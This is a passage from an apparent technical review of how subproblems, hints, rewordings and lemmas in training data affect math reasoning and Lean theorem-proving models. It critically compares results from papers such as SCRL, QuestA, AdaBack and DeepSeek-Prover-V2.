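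From about 150,000 usable problems, they selected training sets of between 4,096 and 32,768. They either chose problems at random, favoured hard ones, spread the choice over combinations of skills, or combined difficulty with variety. Each problem had one solution, so the sets being compared matched in both the number of questions and the number of solutions.

Variety in skills alone did not improve accuracy on MATH, the source of the original problems, but it did help on the harder AIME contests. With 96 attempts at each problem, the model trained on random problems solved 19% and the model trained on varied skills solved 25%. The advantage became clear only with about 16 or more attempts. Variety seems to have widened the range of problems the model could occasionally solve, without making it much more reliable. AIME contests are short, so a few problems could account for much of the gap.

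Combining difficulty and variety gave the best results in nearly every comparison. Training on about 32,000 examples chosen this way gave 45.5% on MATH, compared with 47% for 500,000 examples from the same generator.

A random sample of several thousand problems would almost certainly contain all of the 100 common skills, so the selection must mainly have changed which combinations of skills the model saw and how often it saw them. Oren and colleagues' 5,000 evenly spread database requests probably worked the same way. But skill labels are much coarser than program templates, and two problems that both need algebra may share few steps. Problems with rare combinations may also be harder, so some of the benefit could come from their difficulty.

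The results were different when Havrilla and colleagues tried to create variety during generation. A simple generator wrote variations only on the original MATH problems. Another also built on its own new problems and gave each combination of skills an equal chance of being chosen. After filtering, its data covered about 3,000 combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simple generator. But fine-tuning on the simple generator's data gave 47% on MATH, compared with 44% for the other, and also gave better results on AIME.

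Unequal numbers of usable problems explain part of this result. The diverse generator also kept problems that were hard for the model, and hard problems were more often invalid. It could then use each invalid problem as the starting point for others. Selecting for variety from a finished pool avoided this, which suggests that the weakness was problem quality rather than variety itself.

### Different solutions to the same question

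*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* keeps the questions fixed and changes the steps in their solutions. Its method, EquivAug, turns a calculation into an expression tree and applies rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. Another rule regroups a product, which is how the two ways of calculating James's $110 differ. A language model then writes out the checked calculation as an ordinary solution.

The paper compares EquivAug with the original solutions, with RFT, and with solutions that GPT-4o-mini reworded without changing the method. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after SFT alone and after SFT followed by GRPO.

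| Solutions used in SFT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.9%, then 76.9% | 63.6%, then 83.0% | 62.1%, then 72.5% |
| RFT | 55.7%, then 74.4% | 67.6%, then 80.7% | 66.4%, then 71.9% |
| Reworded | 62.3%, then 74.5% | 75.3%, then 82.9% | 72.2%, then 75.2% |
| EquivAug | 61.7%, then 77.0% | 73.4%, then 83.1% | 67.8%, then 76.4% |

Rewording gave the best results after SFT for all three models, improving on the original solutions by 6 to 12 points. This looks similar to the effect of GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions in MetaMath, where most of the benefit also came from having a different author write the solutions. After GRPO, the reworded solutions were 2.4 points behind the originals for the smallest model, level with them for the second and 2.7 points ahead for Llama.

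EquivAug scored highest after GRPO, and the paper concludes that different steps prepare a model for reinforcement learning better than different wording does. On the two Qwen models, however, it led the original solutions by less than 0.1 points, or about one question in 1,319. In a separate test of how many solutions to use, the smallest model scored 75.1% with five solutions per problem, apparently the same setup that scored 77.0% in the main comparison. If so, scores vary between runs by far more than EquivAug's lead on the Qwen models. Its 3.9-point lead over the original solutions on Llama is more substantial, though reworded solutions came within 1.2 points of it.

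The results are similar on FOLIO, a test of formal logic written in ordinary language. EquivAug was ahead of the next best method by 0.4, 2.7 and 0.4 points after GRPO. Original solutions are a poor baseline here because FOLIO supplies labels, such as true or false, but no reasoning.

The paper also reports that methods which led to more varied reasoning after SFT tended to do better after GRPO, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 on GSM8K. With only four methods for each model, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. Measured diversity and final accuracy both peaked at five solutions per problem and fell with ten or twenty. Applying several rules in a row also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the calculations became unnatural.

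Most of EquivAug's mathematical rules reorder or regroup arithmetic already in the original solution, and none introduces a new idea. A small effect from such modest structural changes does not rule out a larger effect from solutions that use different methods.

Liu and colleagues also saw differences between SFT datasets shrink during reinforcement learning. The gap between two of their models on AIME 2024 fell from 6.6 points to 1.6. An augmentation method that looks valuable after SFT can therefore lose most of its advantage by the end of training.

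### Fresh solutions and later training

Resampling may have a benefit that is not visible in accuracy at the end of SFT. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) trained three versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions, for the same number of updates. The first was trained on one solution to each of 579 problems, repeated about eight times. The second was trained on the same problems equally often, but with a new solution each time. The third was trained on 4,480 problems once each.

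All three versions solved about 95% of 221 held-out MATH problems, as did the model before this training. Sheikh then trained each version on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics. For each version, both stages trained the same adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed.

| Version | After training on solutions | After one pass through the instructions | After short training at three times the learning rate |
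|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| New solutions to the same problems | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| More problems, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |

New solutions to a few hundred problems protected the model as well as thousands of new problems did, so repeating the same texts caused the damage. The result also held in other runs, with solutions from a stronger model, and in two other models. Under the harsher of these two treatments, the model trained on repeated texts lost about 13 to 61 points more than the version trained on many problems.

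Five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost reasoning. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new adapter prevented the loss during the single pass through the instructions, but did not fully prevent it under harsher training.

This matters because researchers often train models on a small dataset for many passes. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose until about the fifth pass and then levelled off. Sheikh's results suggest that some of the harm from repetition may appear only in the next stage of training, and that resampling can avoid it with little extra work.

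The experiment used problems the model could already solve, so it provides little evidence about learning new mathematics. Repetition mainly slowed learning on an artificial skill that the original model lacked, and the version with new solutions lost the most in later training.

### Fine-tuning on subproblems

Training on parts of solutions is an old idea. Yu and colleagues cite work by Shridhar and colleagues, who generated sub-questions with solutions to train smaller models. But none of the experiments above compares subproblems with an equally large set of paraphrases or resampled solutions from the same teacher. In the closest comparison, which added 20,000 examples to MetaMath, questions that required a new step gained about 2 points more than rewordings.

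That gain does not carry over directly to subproblems, because they usually add no new steps when the training set already includes the full solution. The matched experiments also show that a small effect could be hard to detect, since changing the teacher alone moved accuracy by 7 or 8 points.

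## Reinforcement learning experiments with subproblems and hints

Subproblems have a clearer purpose in reinforcement learning than in SFT. A model learns nothing under GRPO from a problem it always fails, and longer training often doesn't help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) follows 147 training problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all of 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three-quarters of them, and nearly all the progress came in the first 400 steps. One remedy is to add subproblems that the model can sometimes solve. Another is to reveal part of the solution during training and hide it at test time.

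### Four subproblems in one attempt

Jiang and colleagues developed Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL). They motivate it with theorems about gradient dead zones, but their experiments tell us more about which part of the method works. They started with 1,024 hard competition problems and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turn each reference solution into a series of four linked subproblems, the last of which is the original problem.

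1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. Four start from the original question alone, and four start from a prompt that lists the whole series.
2. When the prompt lists the series, the model answers the subproblems in order and marks where each answer begins and ends.
3. A checker compares every answer with the known one. Credit stops at the first failure, so an attempt with the first, second and fourth answers right gets credit for only two.
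4. The program computes a separate advantage for each subproblem and applies it only to the text of that answer.
5. Attempts at the original question alone get ordinary GRPO advantages.

Suppose the four attempts at a series get credit for three, one, one and zero subproblems. On the first subproblem, the three successes each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. On the second and third, the best attempt gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. No attempt solved the fourth, so it contributes nothing. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from these four attempts.

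The tests contain only ordinary questions, without subproblems, so any improvement must carry over from the series to problems the model has to solve whole.

### Separate questions or a linked series

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in several ways to test whether the gain comes from having more questions, having easier questions or seeing the subproblems together. The table gives the model's average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks.

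| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on 1,024 hard problems | 40.3% |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2% |
| GRPO on 4,096 separate questions from the subproblem series | 41.7% |
| SCRL with two subproblems | 41.8% |
| SCRL with credit for correct answers after a failure | 41.9% |
| SCRL with three subproblems | 42.8% |
| SCRL with subproblems from a weaker model | 43.0% |
| Same prompts as SCRL, with reward only for the final answer | 43.9% |
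| Full SCRL | 44.2% |

Splitting the series into separate questions gave 4,096 items, including the 1,024 original problems. Training on them beat training on 4,096 whole problems by only 0.5 points. That is too small to count as an advantage for subproblems, since there were no repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

Listing the subproblems together with the original problem made a larger difference. Even with no reward for the intermediate answers, this format reached 43.9%, accounting for 3.6 of the 3.9 points that SCRL gained over GRPO on the original 1,024 problems. Computing separate advantages for each answer added only 0.3 points. This comparison suggests that the detailed credit matters much less than the prompt, although Jiang and colleagues present it as central to the method.

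Accuracy was 2 points lower when a correct later answer earned credit despite an earlier failure than when intermediate answers earned no credit. A later subproblem often states what the earlier ones were meant to establish, so a model can answer it without following the argument.

The comparison between separate questions and the full series is slightly uneven. If every run lasted the standard 300 steps of 128 problems, the model made about 75 attempts at each original problem when the questions were separate. Under SCRL, it made about 150 attempts at the original alone and another 150 at the series. Its attempts were also longer under SCRL, averaging 1,752 tokens, compared with 1,161 under GRPO on the original problems and 905 on the separate questions. Some of SCRL's lead could come from this extra practice. More practice on the original problems alone probably doesn't explain it, because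 the model made about 300 attempts at each under GRPO on the 1,024 original problems and scored lowest.

Longer series worked better, with scores rising steadily from two subproblems to four. The two-subproblem version kept only the original problem and the subproblem just before it, so the easier early subproblems seem to have helped. With more subproblems, more attempts also earned some credit. However, the reported three-subproblem scores on two of the five benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MATH, are identical to those for plain GRPO. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the steady rise is somewhat uncertain.

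The weaker generator was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is about the same size as the model in training. Its subproblems still improved on GRPO by 2.7 points. It had access to the reference solutions, so it only had to split up a solution rather than find one.

None of these training sets contained paraphrases. Adding three rewordings of each of the 1,024 problems would have made another set of 4,096 questions, and GRPO on that set would have shown whether separate subproblems do better than rewordings. If the model always fails a problem, it will usually fail a paraphrase of it too, which is a reason to expect less from paraphrases. But the model may have been able to solve many of the 1,024 problems some of the time, and rewording could help with those.

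### How much the subproblems reveal

An example from Jiang and colleagues suggests why the series helps. A ball leaves one corner of an equilateral triangle and bounces off the sides. In how many directions can it start so that it first returns to a corner after exactly 2,009 bounces?

The standard solution reflects the triangle at each bounce, so the path becomes a straight line through a triangular grid. A path that ends at the grid point (a, b) has 2(a + b) − 3 bounces, so a + b must be 1,006. a and b must also have no common factor, or the ball would reach a corner sooner. That leaves 502 pairs.

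The first subproblem describes the grid and asks for the number of bounces in terms of a and b. The second states the equation 2(a + b) − 3 = 2009, which reveals the answer to the first, and asks how many pairs add up to 1,006. The third explains why pairs with a common factor don't count and asks how many of those pairs there are. Once the model has found both numbers, it only has to subtract 505 from 1,007.

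The model sees all four questions at once, so it doesn't have to come up with the reflected grid, the formula or the condition on common factors. Later questions are likely to reveal such steps because the generator is told to make each question self-contained, which means stating whatever it needs from the earlier ones. The subproblems therefore also act as hints. In this example, the model trained with GRPO answered 6 when given the original question, while the SCRL model answered 502 when given the series. The example doesn't show whether the SCRL model could have solved the original question without the subproblems.

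*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tests hints on 160 training problems that a model had never solved in its first 30 steps of reinforcement learning. Supplying the right intermediate question, without its answer, raised the share solved at least in part within eight attempts from 6.2% to 17.5%. Supplying the correct setup for the solution raised it to 35%. Knowing what to work out next therefore helped, but the model also had trouble working it out.

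SCRL also helped on problems without subproblems. It improved accuracy on two AIME contests and IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, both with one attempt and with 64. The averages below come from the detailed results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 40.5% |
| SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| GRPO | 9.8% | 36.8% |
| SCRL | 13.5% | 41.4% |

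GRPO made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. SCRL avoided that loss and was by far the most accurate on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts it barely improved on the untrained model. SFT on complete solutions let the model solve the widest range of problems. These results are weak evidence that subproblems teach a model to solve new kinds of problem, and better evidence that they help it find solutions it could already reach occasionally.

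The gain also depended on the model. Across all seven benchmarks in the main comparison, SCRL beat GRPO by 4.1 points with the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.7 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Revealing part of a solution

Hints make a problem easier without creating new questions. Suppose a solution has two halves, and a model gets each right 1% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts, or about once in 100 if the prompt includes the first half. The version of James's second subproblem that supplies the 20 pounds works the same way.

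In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this to problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They took the hardest 26,000 of 220,000 problems and put the first part of each written solution into the prompt, without DeepSeek-R1's longer exploratory reasoning. They kept only the problems that the model, Nemotron-1.5B, solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. This model already had extensive training in mathematics. The table shows its average score on five mathematics tests, without hints.

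| Reinforcement learning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| 2,000 steps without hints | 60.4% |
| 2,000 steps with half the solution revealed | 60.3% |
| 100 steps with half revealed, then 1,000 with a quarter | 61.0% |
| 100 steps with half revealed, then 1,900 with a quarter | 63.3% |

Training on hard problems without hints accounted for 7.3 of the 10.1 points of improvement. Hints added the other 2.8 points, or cut the training steps by nearly half for about the same accuracy. Comparing the final model only with the starting model would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the hints.

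The amount of help also mattered. Revealing half the solution throughout training was no better than revealing nothing. With half the solution in the prompt, the untrained model solved 68% of the 26,000 problems in all eight attempts, compared with 25% without a hint. Many problems had become too easy, although the later selection removed these. Revealing a quarter of the solution had much less effect on difficulty, reducing the share of problems with no success in eight attempts only from 15% to 12%. Yet the best run used this weak hint for 95% of its steps. The early stage with stronger hints may have given the model a better start, but Li and colleagues did not try following that stage with training without hints.

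In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) adjust the length of the hint separately for each problem. Their method, AdaBack, reveals a random share of the solution as the hint. The next hint is longer if the model's average reward is too low and shorter if it is high enough. The model first learns to finish a nearly complete solution, then gradually learns to write more of it.

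They built an artificial task that a model learns with this method and fails to learn without it. The input is a string of 16 bits. For each bit Xᵢ, the model writes two more, Yᵢ and Zᵢ. It can choose Yᵢ freely, but Zᵢ must be the parity of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and the previous Z (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones). A random solution is right once in 65,536 attempts on average. If the prompt reveals everything except the last pair, a random guess is right half the time.

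With 1,024 training examples, SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only the output format. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 steps. An earlier method, R3, cuts solutions at fixed points and mixes all the resulting pieces. With R3, the model's average reward was only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 steps.

The effect was smaller on mathematical problems. All models in this table were trained with SFT on complete solutions before reinforcement learning, so the models trained with AdaBack were not the only ones that had seen the solutions.

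| Test | 1B model, ordinary | 1B model, AdaBack | 3B model, ordinary | 3B model, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 43.2% | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K with numbers in base 7 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Two GSM8K problems joined | 6.9% | 11.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| MATH | 7.4% | 9.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 7.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |

AdaBack helped most when the model was weak or the format was unfamiliar. Amani and colleagues found no benefit when a model quickly learned to solve nearly all the training problems, as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did on MATH. Their results also suggest that clean divisions between steps are useful. R3 scored slightly higher than AdaBack on GSM8K, where each step has its own line, but AdaBack scored 1 to 2 points higher on DeepScaleR, where solutions are harder to divide.

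Solutions to earlier subproblems can also serve as hints. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) used problems with three linked parts. Before any training, giving models the solution to the second part raised accuracy on the third by an average of 8.0 points across eight models, compared with 5.5 points for the solution to the first part.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these solutions in the prompt and tested it without them. Accuracy was 19.6% after GRPO without hints and 34.8% after training with hints written by OpenAI's o3-mini. This evidence is weak because there were only 105 training problems and 46 test problems, a language model judged the answers, and the hinted training also used a different reward, with a bonus for good reasoning. SFT with the reference solutions reached 32.6%, so a model may get much of the benefit just from seeing solutions.

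Training with hints can teach a model to solve problems that come with hints instead of problems without them. According to *Teach to Learn* (2026), the two objectives often push the model's parameters in almost unrelated directions. More hints per failed problem made accuracy rise faster at first but fall later, while with a single hint it rose more slowly but kept improving.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares methods once their models have learned the training examples equally well. GRPO with hints about the algorithm reached that point after 60 or 70 steps, compared with 170 for ordinary GRPO. The hinted models did about as well on close variants of the training examples but worse on distant ones. Comparing the runs at the same step would have hidden this, because the hinted models would have learned more of the training examples by then. Li and colleagues found that training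 with hints improved results on tests outside their training set, even without hints at test time, so hints don't inevitably narrow transfer. Their schedule of weakening the hints may have helped.

### Rewording and nested subproblems compared

Dai and colleagues come closest to comparing rewording with a structural change in reinforcement learning. They rewrote the MATH training problems in three ways. The first adds a story unrelated to the mathematics. The second invents an abstract term for a central concept and restates the problem with it. The third replaces a given number with a small problem, like the primes below 12 in James's question.

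They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the original problems together with each kind of rewrite. They also trained it on the original problems with 22,500 rephrasings from MetaMath. They adjusted the number of passes so that every run used the same total amount of data. The last column measures the difficulty of the rewritten questions by how often another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved them.

| Added questions | Average on six tests | Added questions solved |
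|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 79.8% (original questions) |
| MetaMath rephrasings | 40.7% | not reported |
| Story background | 41.0% | 77.3% |
| Abstract term | 41.2% | 76.9% |
| Nested subproblem | 41.5% | 72.0% |
| All three rewrites | 42.2% | not reported |

Nested subproblems scored 0.8 points higher than the rephrasings. This ranking is consistent with extra steps helping more than extra wordings, but difficulty could explain it equally well, because the harder the rewrites were, the more they helped. Even adding a story that left the calculation unchanged gave more than half the benefit of a nested subproblem.

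The choice of model that wrote the rewrites may also explain the gap. OpenAI's o3 wrote the new questions, while the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the MetaMath rephrasings. When Dai and colleagues had the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write all three kinds, the model trained on the combined set scored 41.1% instead of 42.2%. Changing the model that wrote the questions thus made a larger difference than changing from rephrasings to nested subproblems. The runs also used a version of GRPO that gives extra weight to hard questions, which could favour the harder rewrites.

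A nested subproblem makes a problem longer by adding a step, whereas SCRL breaks a long problem into shorter ones. We therefore can't infer much from the success of nesting about whether decomposition helps, though it suggests that extra structure can be useful even when the model could already solve most of the original problems.

### Problems that stay unlearned

The clearest negative result comes from *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, which counts a problem as unlearnable if a model solves it at least once during training but succeeds less than 10% of the time at both the start and the end. For three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable.

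A lack of successes could not explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when the researchers gave the smallest model exactly one correct attempt and seven incorrect ones for each problem, reusing earlier successes where necessary.

They then had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each unlearnable one, as well as subproblems that led to its answer. A second model checked the answers. They trained the smallest model on the unlearnable problems along with similar problems, subproblems or both. It learned the subproblems even faster than it had learned the learnable hard problems, but this barely helped it solve the originals. The similar problems did not help much either. Slight gains appeared after 60 steps, but performance on other problems had stopped improving by then, so the model was probably overfitting.

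One reason may be that the model's rare successes contained little worth reinforcing. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The model treated the region as a flat square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8 and got 32. GRPO rewards this solution because the answer is correct, even though the reasoning is no use for other problems.

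The researchers also compared the parameter changes that correct attempts at different problems would produce. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems, including newly written problems with almost the same structure. Problems that look alike to a person may therefore have little in common for the model. In larger Llama models, further general training on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning made the changes for hard problems more alike. The study did not test whether the problems then became learnable.

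This result conflicts with SCRL less than it seems to. The added subproblems were separate questions, which also gave only a small gain in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The definition excludes problems that the model never solved during training, where theory predicts that subproblems help most. The augmentation experiments also used only a model with half a billion parameters. They show that a model can learn to solve the subproblems and still fail the full problem, but they don't show that a linked series of subproblems would have failed on the same problems.

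### The order of easy and hard examples

The SCRL, QuestA and AdaBack papers all call their methods curricula, which suggests that the methods work because they progress from easy to hard. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order alone. It used artificial word problems that need a known number of steps, and logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. Some runs went from easy problems to hard ones, some went from hard to easy, and others drew from all training levels at random, all with the same number of updates.

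The order made no consistent difference in either SFT or reinforcement learning. For one kind of word problem, the models were trained on problems with one to five steps and then tested on longer ones. These were the GRPO results on problems with at least 11 steps.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
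| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

The experiment shows that the position of easy problems in the training schedule did not matter. It does not count against adding them, since practice on short problems clearly helped with long ones. Mordig and colleagues suggest that researchers pay more attention to the structural diversity of the data than to its order.

Random order probably worked because every stage of training contained plenty of problems that the model could solve. In AdaBack's parity task, the model cannot solve many problems unless the prompt reveals most of the solution, and a gradual schedule was far more efficient there than a fixed mixture. SCRL does not depend on order across training, because each prompt contains the whole series from easy to hard. QuestA's schedule changed both the total amount of help and its order, so its success does not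 show that order alone helps.

### Solutions from outside

SCRL, QuestA and AdaBack all need reference solutions, while ordinary GRPO needs only answers. Comparing them with GRPO therefore mixes the effect of decomposition with the effect of extra information. A fairer baseline would train the model on the same solutions through SFT and then apply GRPO. Amani and colleagues included this baseline. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.9% on GSM8K after ordinary reinforcement learning alone and 36.7% when SFT came first. Using AdaBack after SFT added another 6.5 points.

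Jiang and colleagues tested SFT and GRPO separately but not one after the other. On their seven benchmarks, SFT averaged 28.0%, GRPO 30.9% and SCRL 35.0%. Combining SFT and GRPO could have closed part of the gap to SCRL, particularly since SFT gave the best results with 64 attempts.

A complete reference solution may not always be necessary. In the experiment from *What Outcome RL Buys*, a stronger model wrote intermediate questions without seeing the correct setup. With these questions, 20.0% of the problems were solved at least in part, about as good a result as the 17.5% with questions based on the correct setup. This approach still requires a model that understands the problem better than the one being trained. Theorem provers can rely less on outside solutions, because Lean can check the proof of a proposed lemma even when nobody has proved the theorem.

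## Theorem provers trained on lemmas and subgoals

Each subproblem of a word problem needs a trusted answer, but a lemma in Lean needs only a proof that the checker accepts. The intermediate statements in a Lean proof also have their own lines of code, so a program can split the proof into parts without judging where each step ends. Several leading provers have used these advantages since 2025, but their developers rarely measured how much the added lemmas contributed.

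### From a proof sketch to new theorems

A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The tactic "have" introduces an intermediate statement. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so Lean can check the rest of the argument without it.

Suppose two real numbers add up to 4. A three-line sketch of a proof that their product is at most 4 could look like this:

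```lean
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 4) : a * b ≤ 4 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 4 * (a * b) ≤ (a + b)^2 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Statement h1 is true because squares are never negative. Expanding the squares turns it into h2. Since a + b = 4, h2 implies 4ab ≤ 16, so ab ≤ 4.

Each "sorry" can become a separate training theorem. The one for h2 has two versions.

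| Version | Assumptions | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Without earlier subgoals | a + b = 4 | 4ab ≤ (a + b)² |
| With earlier subgoals as premises | a + b = 4 and 0 ≤ (a − b)² | 4ab ≤ (a + b)² |

Given the premise, the prover only has to expand the squares and rearrange; otherwise it also has to find the starting point, (a − b)². The version with the premise is like the version of James's second subproblem that supplies the 20 pounds. Both versions keep the original theorem's assumptions, whereas a bare word problem lacks the context available in the middle of a full solution.

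The checker accepts a sketch even if one of its lemmas is false, because Lean accepts "sorry" as a proof of anything. For example, if h2 claimed that 4ab ≤ (a + b)² − 1, the final result would still follow, but h2 would be false when a and b are both 2. A prover could search forever without finding a proof of that lemma.

### Subgoals written by a planner

In early 2025, general-purpose models could often plan a proof but struggled to complete one in Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, therefore divided the work between two models:

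1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, reasons about a theorem in ordinary language and writes a sketch with open subgoals.
2. A specialized prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each subgoal, using the earlier subgoals as premises.
3. If it proves all of them, a program inserts the proofs into the sketch, which completes the proof of the original theorem.
4. The finished proof, together with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, becomes a training example.

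The dataset includes only theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go but whose subgoals it could all prove. It has only hundreds of examples, which were used to start training a model to plan and prove by itself. Each example shows a complete argument assembled from parts, so the data is closer to worked solutions than to separate subproblems.

The training theorems for expert iteration also included both versions of each subgoal, with and without premises, because the prover is more likely to prove the subgoals than the original theorems.

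Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 671 billion parameters on the proofs from expert iteration and the composed examples. They trained it further with GRPO, using 32 attempts at each theorem. During GRPO, the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so early in training they added a reward that penalized proofs for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures.

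In April 2025, the finished model proved 82.4% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. With up to 1,024 attempts, it solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, which comes from an undergraduate competition.

The best evidence that the subgoals help comes from MiniF2F's other 244 problems, the validation set. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 220 of them. The finished model made up to 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved only two. A planner with a small prover can therefore solve nearly as many of these problems as a much larger model. However, the pair worked on them throughout training, and the paper does not report how many the small prover would have solved without the planner.

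Comparing proofs with and without written reasoning is less informative, because the reasoning made the large model's output nine times as long and only the reasoning mode was trained with reinforcement learning. The large model solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test with reasoning and 73.8% without. On PutnamBench, the 7-billion-parameter version did better without reasoning, solving 23 problems compared with 11. The large model had failed to solve 13 of those 23. The small model often used two lemmas about the sizes of finite sets from Lean's mathematical library, and the large model's proofs never used them. On those problems, knowing the right existing lemma seems to have mattered more than writing a plan.

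None of the main comparisons isolates the effect of the subgoals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was also much larger than its predecessors, had more training problems from other sources and used a new reasoning mode.

Sketches can be useful as training data even when nobody has filled the gaps. In *Spark-Prover-X1*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) generated more than 4 million formal statements. Existing provers could solve only about half. For the rest, a language model wrote a plan and broke each theorem into "have" statements. Zhou and colleagues checked the logic and syntax, then used the unfinished sketches in further pretraining. This teaches a model to plan proofs of theorems that are too hard for current provers. But nobody has proved the lemmas, so some may be false.

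Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, compared with 9 for the DeepSeek model of the same size when it used reasoning. The sketches may account for little of this difference, because they were only one of about ten kinds of pretraining data and the model also learned from proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a later prover.

### Theorems from failed proofs

A failed proof can also supply subgoals. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) uses the Lean tactic `extract_goal`, which turns an unfinished point in a proof into a standalone theorem. If a prover establishes h1 in the sketch above but gets stuck on h2, the tactic produces the version of h2 with h1 as a premise. This method needs no planner, and the new theorem is one that the prover has reached and failed to prove.

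A failed attempt may contain a mistake, so the theorem extracted from it may be false. Lin and colleagues therefore also added the theorem's negation. In their example, the prover cannot prove that if a = 4, then a is prime, but it can prove the negation, so the mistake still yields a useful exercise.

False statements are common in this kind of data. In a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier collection, checked by people, more than 80% were incorrect translations of the original mathematics. A prover may waste time on such problems unless it can also try to disprove them.

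Lin and colleagues generated other theorems in ordinary language. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, first tried to solve a problem informally. If the prover had failed on that problem, Qwen3-32B wrote simpler problems, each reflecting a core step of its solution. If the prover had succeeded, Qwen3-32B wrote harder variants. A second model translated every new problem into Lean twice, and a third voted on whether each translation was faithful. Qwen3-32B then judged each theorem four times for correctness and difficulty. This filter discarded a theorem as too easy only if all four judgements agreed that it was. It also added the negations of theorems that seemed false.

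The harder variants mix surface and structural changes. The suggestions in the prompt are to change a number, replace a variable with a longer expression, move from real to complex numbers, or use the original result as a step in another problem. Replacing a and b with x² and y² in the theorem above would barely change the proof, while using the bound on ab to prove something else would add a step and a new combination. Lin and colleagues did not test these kinds of variants separately.

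The 32-billion-parameter model went through the following stages:

1. SFT on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2.
2. More SFT, with examples of correcting a proof after reading Lean's error messages.
3. SFT with the new theorems.
4. Reinforcement learning, with half the inputs asking for whole proofs and half for corrections.

After the second, third and fourth stages, they also averaged the model's parameters with those of an earlier version, which kept its attempts more varied.

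In August 2025, the resulting model scored 88.1% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, and 90.4% when it could correct its proofs. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 84.6%, more than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of error messages, reinforcement learning and parameter averaging, but gave no scores from just before and just after the third stage, so the contribution of the new theorems is unknown. Comparing the models with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 doesn't isolate it either, because the Goedel models learned from DeepSeek's proofs and may have inherited some of the benefit of its subgoals.

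One smaller experiment does isolate the effect of subgoals, but only during problem solving, not training. When a proof failed, Lin and colleagues extracted the unsolved part, had the prover solve it separately and put the result back into the proof. This raised accuracy on MiniF2F by 1 to 2 percentage points over generating whole new proofs with the same compute.

### Learning from variants of one theorem

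In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first trained Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. When AlphaProof cannot solve a new problem by searching, it generates variants of that problem and continues reinforcement learning on them.

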